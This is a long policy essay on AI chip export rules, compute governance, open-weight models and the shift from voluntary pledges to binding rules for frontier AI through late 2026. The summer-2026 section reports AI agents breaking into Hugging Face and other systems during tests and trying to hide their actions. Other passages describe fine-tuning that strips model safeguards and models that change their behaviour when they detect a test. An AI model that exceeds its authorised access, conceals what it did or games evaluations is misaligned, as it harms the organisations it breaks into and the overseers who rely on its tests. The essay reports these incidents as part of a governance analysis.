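The interruption immediately stopped work for customers who had done nothing wrong, whereas one that short in uranium deliveries would not have affected any reactor. It also prompted calls in India to speed up the country's own AI plans, the kind of reaction nuclear suppliers had worried about.

### American chip rules, 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export licensing agency, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it closed some loopholes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, noted that BIS kept the licence requirement for all of China. BIS also required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China.

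Chinese companies could still rent the chips abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. Data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, a practice BIS had not clearly forbidden.

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published a global export rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the rule divided countries into three groups: close allies, which faced almost no restrictions; countries under American arms embargoes, which could expect refusal; and all others, which faced intermediate restrictions. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* lists 18 allies in the first group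 and about 120 countries with capped imports. The standard cap was roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027, and a government could double it by aligning its export controls with those of the United States.

Data centre operators could also get more chips by meeting security standards and becoming "validated end users". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the stated aim as giving access to buyers "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". BIS also introduced a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. The control did not cover open-weight models, since requiring a licence to export a file that anyone can download would achieve nothing.

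The diffusion rule came closer than any other government measure to offering AI supply in return for safeguards. But it only permitted buyers to import chips, without promising delivery, and the United States wrote the terms alone. Turkel, writing for the Hudson Institute, reported that the semiconductor industry's trade association thought the rule unenforceable and that even NATO allies such as Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania had complained. Those three were not in the first group, although they had accepted far greater obligations to the United States than any chip buyer would.

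The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, which took 18 months.

### The rules in force in late 2026

The next big change, in January 2026, made it easier to sell chips to China. BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 and began to review applications case by case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters to show that these sales will not delay American customers' orders. An exporter may ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States.

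An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. The buyer must screen its remote users, and the exporter must list any from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Apart from existing limits on military use, these conditions concern who gets the chips and how many, and leave the buyer fairly free to choose what to train on them.

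Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for* (2026) points out that Washington raised its tariff on chips of the same performance at the same time. Because the laboratory tests must take place in the United States, the tariff may apply to chips made in Taiwan on their way to China. Buyers could reasonably question how far security motivated the arrangement.

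BIS then turned to rented computing power. The rule now in force took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers data centres anywhere in the world. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

BIS measures that amount in "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 15,832. The threshold is 12 million, or about 750 H200s. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the chips among several sites that work as one.

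The supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre's operator will not say, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. If the operator of a data centre in Thailand starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

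BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Roughly 40 other countries were already on the list, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates among the additions, with an exception for approved companies, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists only the five countries named above.

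Many lawyers doubted that BIS had the power to do this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, and had supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority. BIS now maintained that its 2023 wording, "for an entity", had always covered some of this renting, and told companies that had read it more narrowly to report themselves.

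A Malaysian data centre planned in early 2025 would have faced a cap that Washington never enforced, then 18 months without a licence requirement, and then a licence requirement that also covers how it uses chips it already has. Nuclear buyers complained of similar changes in 1978, when the US Congress told the administration to renegotiate agreements the buyers had already signed.

The November rule also formally abolished the validated end-user scheme for data centres and the control on model weights. Abolishing the scheme was probably a mistake, at least for encouraging safeguards. An operator in Malaysia can still keep good records and win licences one at a time, but it can no longer earn a general authorisation by investing in security.

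### What the suppliers offer

The Trump administration has also tried to sell more. In July 2025 it ordered a programme to export complete American AI systems. Groups of companies offer chips, data centres, models, security and applications as a package, and government agencies help with finance. Every package must still comply with American export controls, so buyers remain exposed to changes in the rules.

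The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed using AI applications to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. This is close to the reasoning behind nuclear fuel assurances. A health ministry that can rely on a good American diagnostic system has less reason to pay for a national supercomputer. The Anthropic order a year later damaged that argument by showing that other countries could not fully rely on American systems.

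Some governments have nonetheless aligned themselves more closely with the United States in the hope of better access. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) celebrates the fact that Israel and Qatar, which had no formal relations, both joined an American-led framework for AI and its supply chains. They joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, apparently drawn by the prospect of supply. But joining did not guarantee Israel favourable terms. Holland & Knight warns that many Israeli chip designers face immediate disruption under the November rule, because Israel is not in the groups of countries whose designers can qualify as "authorized".

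China's offer is easier to accept but vaguer. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, to help developing countries build AI capacity and take part in setting rules.

| Offer | What a buyer gets | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| US diffusion rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Chips up to a national cap, and more for secure data centres | Security standards and, for a higher cap, aligned export controls |
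| US export programme, from July 2025 | A package of chips, models and services, sometimes with finance | American suppliers and current US export controls |
| US rule of November 2026 | Chips, subject to a licence in some countries | Checks on data centre customers, including their owners |
| China's proposed organisation, July 2025 | Training, shared technology and a voice in rules | No chip security conditions in the original proposal |

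None of these gives a buyer access to a stock outside the supplier's control under published conditions, which the fuel bank in Kazakhstan gives to states that qualify.

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, proposed a more complete bargain. Members of his "Chips for Peace" would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and cooperating to keep non-members from obtaining dangerous systems. The United States and its allies would lead because they control the chip supply, but most states willing to accept the terms could join. A member that broke the terms could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models.

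He would leave regulation to national governments and have an international organisation set standards, carry out inspections and organise mutual reviews. The agreement would not cover models without dangerous abilities. This would spare most AI users from controls, but somebody would have to decide which abilities are dangerous, and AI companies hold most of the evidence.

The benefits of such a bargain have to be generous enough to attract members but useless to a member that later cheats. This is difficult because a country could join, receive chips and model weights, and leave with them. O'Keefe acknowledges the problem and suggests subsidised use of models, help in adapting them, reserved computing capacity or cash. Subsidised remote use is safest for the supplier because it can be withdrawn, which is also its main drawback for a buyer.

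The choice of members causes a second problem. O'Keefe thinks the group might at first resemble COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western states coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc. COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the control lists. Restricting membership can therefore help a club keep its rules current, since a more open one may be unable to agree on any. But China would have no reason to follow the rules of a club that excludes it, and O'Keefe notes that Beijing is trying to build its own chip industry.

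The nuclear bargain was also better for buyers in one respect, because NPT members have a treaty right to peaceful nuclear technology, even if suppliers have interpreted it narrowly. O'Keefe would create obligations to share the benefits of AI but leaves open what they would require. He sensibly wants recipient countries to help write them from the start, since many of those countries feel that the IAEA's assistance never delivered what it promised.

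### Proliferation resistance for chips and models

Any such bargain depends on measures that make misuse harder to carry out or easier to detect. The nuclear distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic barriers applies fairly well to AI. A refusal that developers train into a model is an intrinsic barrier, while a cloud company's check on its customers is an extrinsic one.

| Measure | Purpose | Main gap |
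|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | Prevent theft of a model | Nobody can recover a stolen copy |
| Chip location checks | Detect smuggling | They do not show who is using the chip |
| Monitored cloud access | Identify customers and stop misuse | Customers can hide behind intermediaries |
| Model safeguards | Refuse harmful requests | Further training can remove them |

An early attempt to give conditional access to model weights failed. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and about a week later a copy was available online. Companies protect their most valuable models much better, but outsiders have little evidence about whether those protections would stop a foreign intelligence service.

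Location checks use the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen would take at least about 26 milliseconds. If a chip that should be in southern Malaysia replies in three milliseconds, it is not in Shenzhen. A reply after 30 milliseconds doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because the network may be slow.

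Smuggling is a real problem that location checks could address. Gomes cites an American case against a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, or seven times the threshold in the November rule. Whether location checks would have stopped the network depends on how well the chips protect their keys. O'Keefe writes that nobody yet knows how robust such hardware would be against a well-resourced opponent. Location checks would also not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia.

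Monitored cloud access is meant to control the renting of computing power. It is the only one of the four measures that works after delivery without special hardware, because the provider can see how much computing power a customer uses and cut the customer off. But the provider has to know who the customer is. When the US government told Anthropic to exclude foreigners, the company shut out everyone, which suggests that it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. Corporate customers are even harder to identify, because an intermediary can rent the chips and pass on the results. BIS tries to cover such cases, but has to rely mostly on paperwork from private companies.

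Model safeguards have the clearest test results, and those results are poor. Qi and colleagues, whose work Gomes describes, undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents. Britain's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes could be enough to remove safeguards. The nuclear counterpart is denaturing bomb material, but reversing that would have required a chemical or enrichment plant.

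These measures can still work in combination, because stolen weights need chips to run at scale and smuggled chips need a data centre with plenty of power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia will make data centres disclose both their chip imports and their electricity use. Comparing the two is closer to nuclear accounting than anything in the American rules, since a data centre that uses far more power than its declared chips need would give inspectors a reason to investigate.

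### When less compute is enough

The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling because researchers find better methods, whereas the physical minimum of fissile material needed for a bomb changes little. A control on computing power that is strict today may therefore be loose in three years.

The threshold in the November rule shows how this could happen. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training. Suppose a company rents 750 of them and keeps them at 40 per cent of their peak:

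750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The rented chips would need nearly 13 months to perform that many. If better methods halved the number of operations needed every year, the same chips could train an equally capable model three years later in about seven weeks. This rate of improvement is hypothetical, but a fixed threshold will go out of date at any positive rate.

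*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international system that could halt dangerous training runs, with limits built into chips and a global register of chip locations. They accept that fixed limits would become obsolete and suggest that an expert panel revise them regularly. For example, if a new model matched an older one's test scores with half the computing power, the panel could lower the limit. This is a sensible job for a technical review body, but each reduction would subject more companies and universities to the controls, so the panel would face heavy pressure to delay.

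The cost of running models is falling even faster. Gomes cites an estimate that the price of using a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. This drop makes AI much more available to poor countries, but it does not let them train frontier models, because the computing power needed for training is still growing and remains concentrated. Lower prices also mean that chip controls have less and less effect on what people do with existing models.

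### Open weights as assured supply

Releasing a model's weights openly is the strongest guarantee of supply anyone has offered. A ministry that has downloaded a model can adapt it to local languages, and neither Washington nor Beijing can switch it off. Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, argues that open weights are one of the few practical ways for countries that cannot train their own models to build national AI capacity. His argument is more topical now that Brazil is on the new American licence list.

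He also argues that restrictions do not remove the risks, because people who cannot get a model through a monitored service may use an unmonitored one, buy smuggled chips or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. The smuggling cases support him on chips. His evidence on models is less direct. The many downloads and derivative models he cites show that demand is large, but they do not show that restrictions cause more misuse than openness would.

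Open models have generally trailed the best closed ones by months. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first offered a comparable system, and claimed similar performance at a fraction of the cost. Gomes takes this as proof that export controls alone cannot prevent highly capable models, and he is right that they cannot. But the case is weaker evidence of how tighter controls would have worked, because DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 H800 chips, a type that American rules had allowed Nvidia to sell to China until late 2023.

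The main objection to open release is that it assures supply to everybody, including criminals and weapons programmes. A developer that publishes weights cannot refuse a user the way a fuel bank can refuse a state. Gomes replies that Qi and colleagues also broke the safeguards of a closed model, using OpenAI's own service for customising it. This is true, but OpenAI could inspect the training examples, block the customer or close the service, none of which it could do with a downloaded copy.

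Open weights are also an incomplete guarantee of access. The buyer keeps the current model but has no right to the next one, and the company may stop publishing weights. Running a large model still requires chips, so the buyer remains subject to export rules. These limits hardly matter to a hospital that needs a reliable translator, since an older, smaller model may be good enough for years. They matter much more to a government that wants to defend its networks against attackers who have the latest systems.

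Gomes wants to keep weights open and build the safeguards into chips, which would verify what they are running and limit unapproved work. An international body somewhat like the IAEA would oversee the system. But whoever controls the approvals could withhold them, which would take away the independence that made open weights attractive. Smaller models can also run on ordinary computers without such chips, as Gomes points out, so hardware controls would be more useful for large training runs than for the small, modified models that worry him.

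If open models reach a given ability some months after closed ones, keeping the newest weights private mainly gives defenders time to prepare, and how much that helps depends on the danger. Software companies can use a few months with a restricted model to find and fix many of the flaws in their products before attackers have the same tool. Developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer, so the same delay helps less against biological misuse, and the case against releasing the weights at all is stronger.

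## Voluntary pledges and binding rules for frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

American export rules bind the companies that sell chips and rent out computing power, but leave developers free to decide how to test a new model and when to release it. From 2023 the leading developers addressed testing and release mostly through voluntary pledges. The European Union turned some of these pledges into law, and after a series of accidents in the summer of 2026 some developers asked for more outside control.

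### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release with outside help, share information about risks with governments and each other, guard unreleased weights against theft, and publish what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations covering much the same subjects came into force.

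In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues broke each promise into specific actions and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

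These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that protects its model weights well but says nothing about it gets the same zero as one that does nothing, and companies have good reasons to keep security details private. Some signatories, such as Adobe, also have less to protect than OpenAI does. But the public cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, which is a serious defect in a promise meant to reassure it.

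At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks and to say at what point a model's risks would become intolerable. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that point.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 per cent. The criteria are demanding, and a good framework does not guarantee good conduct. But most of the frameworks did not put a number on the risk the company would accept or specify the AI abilities that would make it stop, which makes it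 hard to hold the company to a limit.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No company has a significant lead in a close race, so a pledge on those terms binds a company least when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The change is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic signed in Seoul, but the other signatories had no procedure for objecting.

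*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) divides accountability into three parts: outsiders can see what an organisation did, a competent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. Anthropic published its new policy, so outsiders could see the change, but no public body could demand an explanation or impose a penalty. Rost rates American regulation of medical devices as strong on accountability because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices before sale and can order recalls. For the most capable AI systems, he describes voluntary pledges as the mechanism that operates in practice.

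### The European Union's powers

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market to document it, give other companies the information they need to build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If a model may pose systemic risk, which the EU presumes when its training compute exceeds a set threshold, its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission.

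These duties resemble the White House promises quite closely, but the Commission can enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to fix a problem. It can also restrict a model, order it off the market, or fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

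A developer can show that it complies with the law by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted with the industry. Most of the leading American developers signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still had to comply with the law, but it would have to show compliance in some other way.

By late November 2026, there was no clear public case of the Commission fining a developer or ordering a model off the market under these powers. The powers were less than four months old, so this is weak evidence about how firmly the Commission will act. Regulators usually begin with questions and meetings, which can stay private for a long time, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

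The law's scope is a more lasting problem. Its duties depend on a model being on the European market, so there is some doubt about whether they cover a model that causes damage during a test in California before its release, which is roughly what happened in July.

### The summer of 2026

During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes both cases. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

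The companies had promised in 2023 to test their models before release, but in these incidents the tests themselves caused the damage. A rule that applied only at release would have taken effect too late to prevent it. The incidents also weakened the argument that developers understood their own systems well enough to supervise them alone.

Some developers changed their position. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, developers to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment.

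Embedded evaluators could see unreleased models and internal test results, which the UN's scientific panel cannot. They would not be independent if the developer could dismiss them. Their independence would also depend on who chose and paid them, whether they could publish without permission, and what happened if they told the developer to stop. Amodei's own company had withdrawn an important promise seven months earlier, which is a good reason to put such arrangements into law.

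The US government chose another pledge, a White House accord that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

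Auditing improves on the promises of 2023 in one way, because an auditor can look at evidence that a company would not publish. But auditors normally check conduct against an agreed standard, and in AI safety the companies still write most of the standards, so an auditor could truthfully certify that a developer had followed a weak policy.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. The two governments held another dialogue in September 2026, during a round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes it as the first under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Holding the dialogue within the trade talks gave it powerful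 backers but also tied it to disputes over tariffs and chips.

After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the American term.

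The White House gave no starting date for the US-China channel on AI incidents and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. A military hotline can start with a telephone and a list of names, but an AI incident usually begins inside a company, and the government has to learn of it before it can warn its rival.

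Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy whom VOA interviewed, thinks both countries need domestic rules first. Their main AI companies would have to report serious incidents to the government, and the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He suggests that one trigger might be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

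Triolo's threshold would require the United States to report an agent that entered a Chinese company's server and did nothing further, while Chan's probably would not. The lower threshold would give earlier warning, but Beijing would also learn more about what American models can do and how often their developers lose control of them. China would face the same trade-off, and each side would wonder whether the other was reporting everything.

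In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave the dialogue a more technical purpose, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be new, since China has never joined the international network's tests, but it could mean sharing some of the more sensitive test methods.

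Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department issued its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports warm words but no major breakthrough. According to the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI. Their trade truce was due to expire in January, so a dispute over chips or minerals could easily interrupt the AI talks as well.

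The meeting's one claim of agreement came from Bessent, who told CNBC that both presidents had accepted that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This is compatible with Bessent's account but considerably vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

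Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more operations, which makes it more ambitious and harder to apply. A human is involved whether a commander confirms every strike or approves a whole campaign and leaves software to choose thousands of targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained which of these it meant or how anyone would check.

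The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, just within their own deadline. Three days before the meeting, in an article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would take them from warning each other about accidents to agreeing on ways to prevent them.

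China and the United States have more basis for cooperation on AI than their rivalry suggests. China already requires developers of many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before release, although its rules deal largely with content. The United States has no comparable federal law, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. For now, the United States can exchange practices with China but cannot easily promise that American companies will adopt them.

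### The case for review without obligations

Legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add the chapter on general-purpose models later. More than five years passed between the proposal and the enforcement of that chapter, whereas the UN panel wrote its first report in three months. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train the top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in 14 years, an average of about 4.5 times a year. At that rate, it would have grown roughly 3,000 times between the Act's proposal and the chapter's enforcement.

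A review can also include governments that would refuse an obligation. China, India and Saudi Arabia all have nominees on the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, and it is hard to imagine all three ratifying a treaty on model testing soon. If negotiators began with a treaty, the talks might shrink to a group of allies who already agreed.

The most substantial reason to wait before legislating is that a law requiring safe models needs a test for safety, and the existing tests are unreliable. Rost argues that when a model detects a test and changes its behaviour, even full access to its weights and training records does not solve the problem. He contrasts frontier AI with the narrower systems in medical devices, which FDA reviewers can still assess. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, none of them generative. If lawmakers write a poor test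 into law, companies will learn to pass it, and their passing may give people false reassurance.

This is a strong objection to a legal standard of safety, but most of the obligations under discussion do not require such a standard. A government can require a developer to report a break-in, keep records of its tests or give evaluators access even if nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe. Most of the EU's duties are of this kind. Such obligations would also produce the evidence that the reviewers lack, since developers now decide what to disclose.

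How quickly rules can change also depends partly on how they are drafted. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the AI Act lets the Commission update its compute threshold without sending the whole law back to Parliament. The members of the Montreal Protocol adjust their limits in a similar way. Reviews are quick to write, but governments can take as long as they like to act on them. Three editions of the International AI Safety Report had appeared before the break-ins, and none obliged developers to contain their agents during tests.

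### The case for obligations now

Competition can stop developers from taking a precaution that all of them would prefer. Suppose two companies could each fix a safety flaw by pausing for three months. A company that pauses alone loses $6 billion in business to the other. If both pause, each loses only $1 billion in delayed sales. Each pause also prevents harm worth $1.5 billion to each company, including the one that did not pause. These invented figures give the following results for one company, in billions of dollars:

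| | The other company pauses | The other company carries on |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | +2 | −4.5 |
| It carries on | +7.5 | 0 |

Each company earns more by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on and gain nothing, although each would gain $2 billion if both paused. A promise to pause does not change these payoffs, but a penalty of more than $5.5 billion for carrying on would make pausing the better choice whatever the other company does.

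The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual sales might not be enough to deter violations. For a developer with $100 billion in sales, the maximum is $3 billion, and the expected fine falls to $1.5 billion if the company thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of avoiding detection. An order to withdraw a model from Europe could cost much more. This suggests that the Commission's power to restrict a model matters more than its power to fine, at least for the biggest developers.

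The record of the pledges supports the same conclusion. The average company could show that it had done about half of what it promised the White House, and a company that had promised to pause changed its mind when competitors came close. Rost is cautious about this kind of inference because his six cases cannot show whether oversight weakens because models become more capable or because companies design weak arrangements for themselves. Better law would help a good deal if the cause is weak design, but even a well-designed regulator may struggle if the cause is growing capability.

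Advocates also argue that there is little time. Al Ramiah and colleagues, two of whom list an affiliation with campaigns or groups that want to slow AI down, cite a forecast that developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. They distrust tests of dangerous abilities because testers only look for failures they have thought of, and would limit training compute instead. They add that rules need somebody to set the limit, something to stop or punish violations, and inspectors to check compliance. They compare this to income tax, which works because a legislature sets the rates, employers withhold the money and auditors examine the accounts.

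The short deadline is also a problem for their plan. They admit that some of the mechanisms, particularly changes to chips, are not ready. If the danger is only a year or two away, a global treaty that depends on new hardware will probably arrive too late. The forecast they rely on is one of many, and quite an early one. A short deadline makes a better case for duties that governments could impose quickly under national law, such as reporting incidents and admitting outside evaluators.

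Critics of binding rules reply that one government's law may move the activity elsewhere. American companies have already released some AI products later in Europe than in other places, and a country that restrained only its own developers might let a rival take the lead. Bessent made a version of this argument in November when he called an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The argument is reasonable against a long unilateral pause, but much weaker against a duty to report break-ins, which places little burden on a careful company.

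### A pact of two or a review open to all

The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the known computing power in large AI supercomputers, so a pact between them could cover most frontier training without waiting for 191 other governments. A review open to all can examine the whole problem, but it has no power to compel anyone to act.

| Subject | Pact between the United States and China | Review open to all |
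|---|---|---|
| Training of frontier models | Could limit most of it, if each side could check the other | Can describe it from published evidence |
| Secret test results | The two governments might exchange some | Members have no right to see them |
| Military use | Within reach, as the Shenzhen talks showed | Outside the UN panel's mandate |
| Open weights already in circulation | Cannot recall the copies | Can follow what the models are able to do |
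| Developers in other countries | Not bound | Included in the study |
| Incidents in other countries | No warning unless the pact requires one | Can analyse them afterwards |
| Access for poorer countries | Neither party has to provide it | Can identify the gaps but supplies nothing |

The first row depends on each government being able to check how the other uses its chips. Methods for doing this are at an early stage, and neither government has offered to let the other into its data centres. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two governments can agree on. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives it little reason to accept a limit that would preserve the gap. McGuire does see some value in the dialogue as a way for the two governments to understand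 the risks and build confidence.

Other countries also have reason to object to a pact between only the US and China, much as nuclear buyers objected to rules that the suppliers wrote in London. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for global governance, the Chinese foreign ministry answered that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This suits China, which can draw on support from other countries at the UN. But the US government trusts the UN less than other channels, and it voted against the UN panel.

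Each arrangement could fill some of the other's gaps. An open review could define a serious incident, so that the two governments would not have to negotiate the definition during a crisis and everyone else would have a standard to use. The two governments could then let other states join the incident channel. Australia had an agent in its health data portal, and under the arrangement announced in September, neither Washington nor Beijing would have had a duty to tell Australia.
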